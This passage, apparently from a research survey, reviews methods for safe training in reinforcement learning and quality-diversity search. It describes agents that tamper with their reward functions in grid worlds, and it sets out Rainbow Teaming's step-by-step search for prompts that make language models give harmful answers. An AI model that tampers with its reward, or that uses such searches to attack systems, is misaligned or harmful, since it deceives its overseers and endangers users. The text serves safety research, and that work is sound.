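*Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (Nilsen, 2021) gives a clear example of a task with both safe and unsafe solutions. Nilsen evolved small neural networks to control an agent in two grid worlds, so the archives held behaviors, not tasks. In each world, the agent could earn reward honestly or by tampering, which meant changing the reward function or feeding it false information. A safety score counted only the reward earned honestly, and the search did not use this score.

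In the first world, the reward depended on where the agent left a diamond and three rocks. The best honest solution earned 93 points, while tampering could earn more than 200. A search that optimized only reward lost its honest solutions, and by the end its safest agents scored about zero on safety. MAP-Elites kept the best honest solution in all ten runs when the descriptor was the final positions of the four objects. Honest and tampering agents presumably tended to leave the objects in different places, so they did not compete for the same cell.

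In the second world, the agent was supposed to water tomato plants, but it could earn more by going to a place that made the plants seem watered. Here Nilsen also tested a general-purpose descriptor, the list of actions the agent took. With this descriptor, a method that combines novelty search with competition between similar candidates ended with every agent tampering in all ten runs. The agents took different actions, but they all tampered in the same way.

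A diverse archive can therefore preserve safe behavior, but it doesn't indicate which behavior is safe. In the first world, anyone who picked the agent with the highest reward would have picked one that tampered.

### Excluding hacking from a language model's training

A recent case suggests how much of a skill a learner can acquire after its developers remove the most relevant material. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish its weights, the files that let other people run and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company first reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It did this by removing cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian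 news report.

Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. It scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the removal. The previous model had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The score rose by 48 points with the removal and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so excluding the material prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

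One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The model may also have already known a good deal about security. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in the later stages of training. Filtering the new material would not erase what the base had already learned.

The analogy with a task archive is loose. Moonshot removed a subject from its training data and did not run a QD search with a hazard limit. The test also measured what the model could do on request, not whether it would attack anything unprompted. And few dangerous skills are as close to a useful one as hacking is to programming; a delivery robot, for example, may remain quite bad at crossing roads if it never trains near one.

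Excluding hazardous tasks also has a downside for defenders. InternetUA reports that Moonshot thinks open models can improve security because they let more organizations check their own software. A model that is worse at finding flaws would presumably help those organizations less.

### A teacher that rescues the learner

Another approach is to leave the task as it is and interrupt the learner before it does harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes a second program, the teacher, that has a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention has a set of trigger states, in or near danger, and a rule for moving the learner from those states to a safe one. The teacher chooses which intervention to use at each stage of training. It does not need to be able to perform the task itself.

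Turchetta and colleagues prove that the learner will never violate the safety constraint during training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single step can lead from outside the trigger states to an unsafe one. For example, if the delivery robot can hit a person only from within half a meter, a teacher that always stops it at that distance prevents every collision.

A second result concerns what happens after the teacher has gone. Let $\kappa$ be the average number of visits to unsafe states that the designer will accept per attempt. During training with intervention $i$, let $\kappa_i$ be the limit on such visits and $\tau_i$ the limit on visits to trigger states, where the teacher steps in. If

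$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa,$$

then any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that meets the training limits also meets the real one. Suppose the designer accepts 3 collisions per 100 deliveries. A robot that needs no more than 2 rescues and has no more than 1 collision per 100 deliveries in training will then be safe enough alone, because at worst every rescue becomes a collision. The result does not promise that the robot will learn such a policy.

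The main experiment used a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that the craft could not sense. One intervention kept the craft inside a narrow funnel above the pad, and another used a wider funnel. The teacher learned to start with the narrow funnel and switch to the wide one. The table gives averages over ten learners for each kind of training.

| Training | Failures during training | Failure rate afterwards, without a teacher |
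|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |

Turchetta and colleagues explain that the safest training produced the most dangerous learner because the narrow funnel kept learners from experiencing large parts of the environment. Changing the intervention during training recovered most of the loss. With noisy sensors, learners trained this way failed slightly less often than those trained without a teacher (10.5% against 11.8%).

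Rescues can also be too forgiving. In a second experiment, learners crossed a grid with dangerous lakes, and some interventions moved them back one step. Learners trained only with these one-step rescues stopped improving because they could recover from mistakes in a way the real environment did not allow. The best sequence began with one-step rescues and later sent the learner back to the start after each mistake.

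For the delivery robot, a teacher of this kind could make task A safe to practice, whatever solution the robot tried. But Turchetta and colleagues assume that someone supplies the interventions before training starts. A search that keeps generating tasks would need new interventions, and each would have to cover every way of doing harm in its task. This is probably manageable for collisions, but it is much harder for tasks written as free-form code or text, where it may not be clear what a safe state would be.

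### Choosing tasks the learner can do safely

In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) choose tasks according to how safely the learner currently performs them, rather than interrupting the learner. A task may therefore be too dangerous now but acceptable later, when the learner is more skilled. A fixed hazard score can't reflect this change because it depends only on the task.

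In their experiments, a task is a goal that the learner has to reach, defined by its position and by how close the learner has to get. Entering a hazardous area incurs a cost. Their method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), works in three phases:

1. Favor tasks on which the learner incurs little cost.
2. Once the median cost is below a limit, favor tasks on which it earns high rewards.
3. Once the median reward is also high enough, move toward the tasks the designer ultimately wants the learner to perform.

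When SCG chooses the next set of tasks, it requires every task $x$ in the set to satisfy

$$V_r(x) \ge \zeta \quad\text{and}\quad V_c(x) \le \tilde D,$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the learner's estimated reward and cost on the task, and $\zeta$ and $\tilde D$ are the limits. Subject to these conditions, it gets as close as it can to the designer's target tasks.

The researchers measured safety during training by summing how far each episode's expected cost exceeded the permitted level, so a safe episode does not offset an unsafe one. If the permitted level is 1 and the expected costs in three episodes are 0.5, 3 and 2, the total is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

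Ordinary methods for ordering tasks can do badly on this measure. In a maze, one such method moved the goals step by step from the start toward the target area and placed many in the hazardous zone on the way. Those goals were close to the start, so the learner could earn high rewards there. SCG mostly moved its goals around the hazard.

Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with eight other methods in the maze and in more realistic simulations of driving a car and pushing a box. Only SCG reached both zero final cost and the highest success rate in all three. It also had the fewest violations during training among the methods that learned to perform that well. In the maze, two other methods had similar or fewer violations, but their success rates varied from run to run.

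Without the initial safety-first phase, several runs in the box-pushing simulation also produced learners that were still unsafe after training. However, SCG does not guarantee a limit on the number of violations. It measures how unsafe a task is by having the learner attempt it, and if the first tasks are unsafe, it may need several rounds to find safe ones.

A QD task generator could use SCG's first phase by giving the learner the archived tasks it already performs safely. The third phase is harder to transfer because it requires a known set of target tasks, which an open-ended search usually lacks.

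*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) uses a different curriculum, in which constraints start loose and gradually tighten. This makes sense for a resource limit, such as the length of a language model's reasoning, because exceeding it early in training hurts nobody. For a hazard limit, it has the same drawback as a tolerance that shrinks during the search.

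### Measuring the finished policy

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates how often a trained policy will break a safety rule. The method runs the policy 1,000 times and records which runs break the rule. From these runs, it draws two boundaries around the situations that seem safe, one strict and one generous, and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

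Situations between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe". The method continues training the policy from starting points that lead to such situations, then recalculates the bounds. The table compares this with the same amount of extra ordinary training.

| Simulation | Before | After ordinary training | After training on uncertain situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 11–41% | 20–45% | 9–18% |
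| Balancing a pole | 21–48% | 21–43% | 10–15% |

Unlike a filter on tasks, these guarantees apply to the learner itself, but they cover only one policy in one environment and assume that its runs in real use will resemble its runs in training. The delivery robot would need a separate assessment for each kind of place it worked in, and another whenever further training changed its policy. An upper bound of 18% also means that nearly one run in five might break the rule.

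The bounds improved because the method steered the learner toward situations that might be dangerous. This and the poor results of the narrow funnel support the view that a learner needs some experience of hazards.

### Filling an archive with hazards on purpose

Suppose the delivery robot trains on D, the crossing with a signal, but never on C, the crossing through traffic. If the signal breaks, the robot will have to cross without one, which it has never practiced. Excluding C may therefore have made training safer but the finished robot more dangerous. People who favor supervised exposure would first have the robot practice at such a crossing in a simulator and reward it for waiting or calling for help.

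The best-known use of QD search for this purpose is Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, developed to find and repair weaknesses in language models. Its candidates are prompts that lead a model to give harmful answers, so it fills its archive with the kind of material that a hazard limit would exclude. The grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of request. The search repeats these steps:

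1. Pick a stored prompt and a different cell, with a preference for cells whose present prompts work poorly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to suit that cell, and discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Give the new prompt to the model under test.
4. Have a judge compare the answer with the one that the cell's present prompt produced, and keep whichever prompt led to the more harmful answer.

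After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against each of two Llama models, and 98% against each of two other models. On average, prompts were about half as successful against models they had not been developed for. This is direct evidence that someone could misuse a stolen archive of forbidden tasks, even against a different system.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used such archives to make a model safer. They ran the search 15 times against a small Llama 2 model, which gave them 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. A larger model wrote a safe refusal for each prompt in 12 of the archives, and they trained the small model on these pairs. They kept the other 300 prompts for testing.

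| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the 300 held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of a different attack method | 14% | 0% |
| Success of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics score | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge score | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The training reduced the model's general ability only slightly, but the model's success against the held-out prompts overstates how safe it became. Those prompts came from the same kind of search, against the same version of the model, as the training prompts. A new search could look for the trained model's remaining weaknesses, and 39% of the prompts in its final archive worked. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and training to lower this figure, but did not test this. None of the reported scores measures how often the trained model refuses harmless requests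 that sound dangerous.

Samvelyan's thesis reports that Meta later used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

The model in this experiment saw dangerous requests and learned to refuse them, rather than practicing harmful answers. The robot could likewise train on C with a reward for refusing to cross or for getting across quickly. The situation is equally dangerous either way, but only the reward for getting across quickly teaches dangerous behavior.

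Whether exposure helps therefore depends on the danger. Supervised practice can reduce the danger that a learner fails to recognize or handle a situation. It makes things worse when the skill itself is dangerous, as with writing working cyberattacks, and the Kimi result suggests that excluding such tasks removes only part of that danger.

Developers could combine the two approaches by using the feasible archive for the learner's ordinary training and a guarded set of forbidden tasks to test it and teach it to stop or refuse. A two-population method already collects such a set, but its selection by violation favors tasks just over the limit, and a thorough test would also need severe ones. The developers would have to reserve some of the forbidden tasks for testing and run a new search after each round of training, since the 300 held-out prompts alone would have made the Llama model look almost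 perfectly safe.
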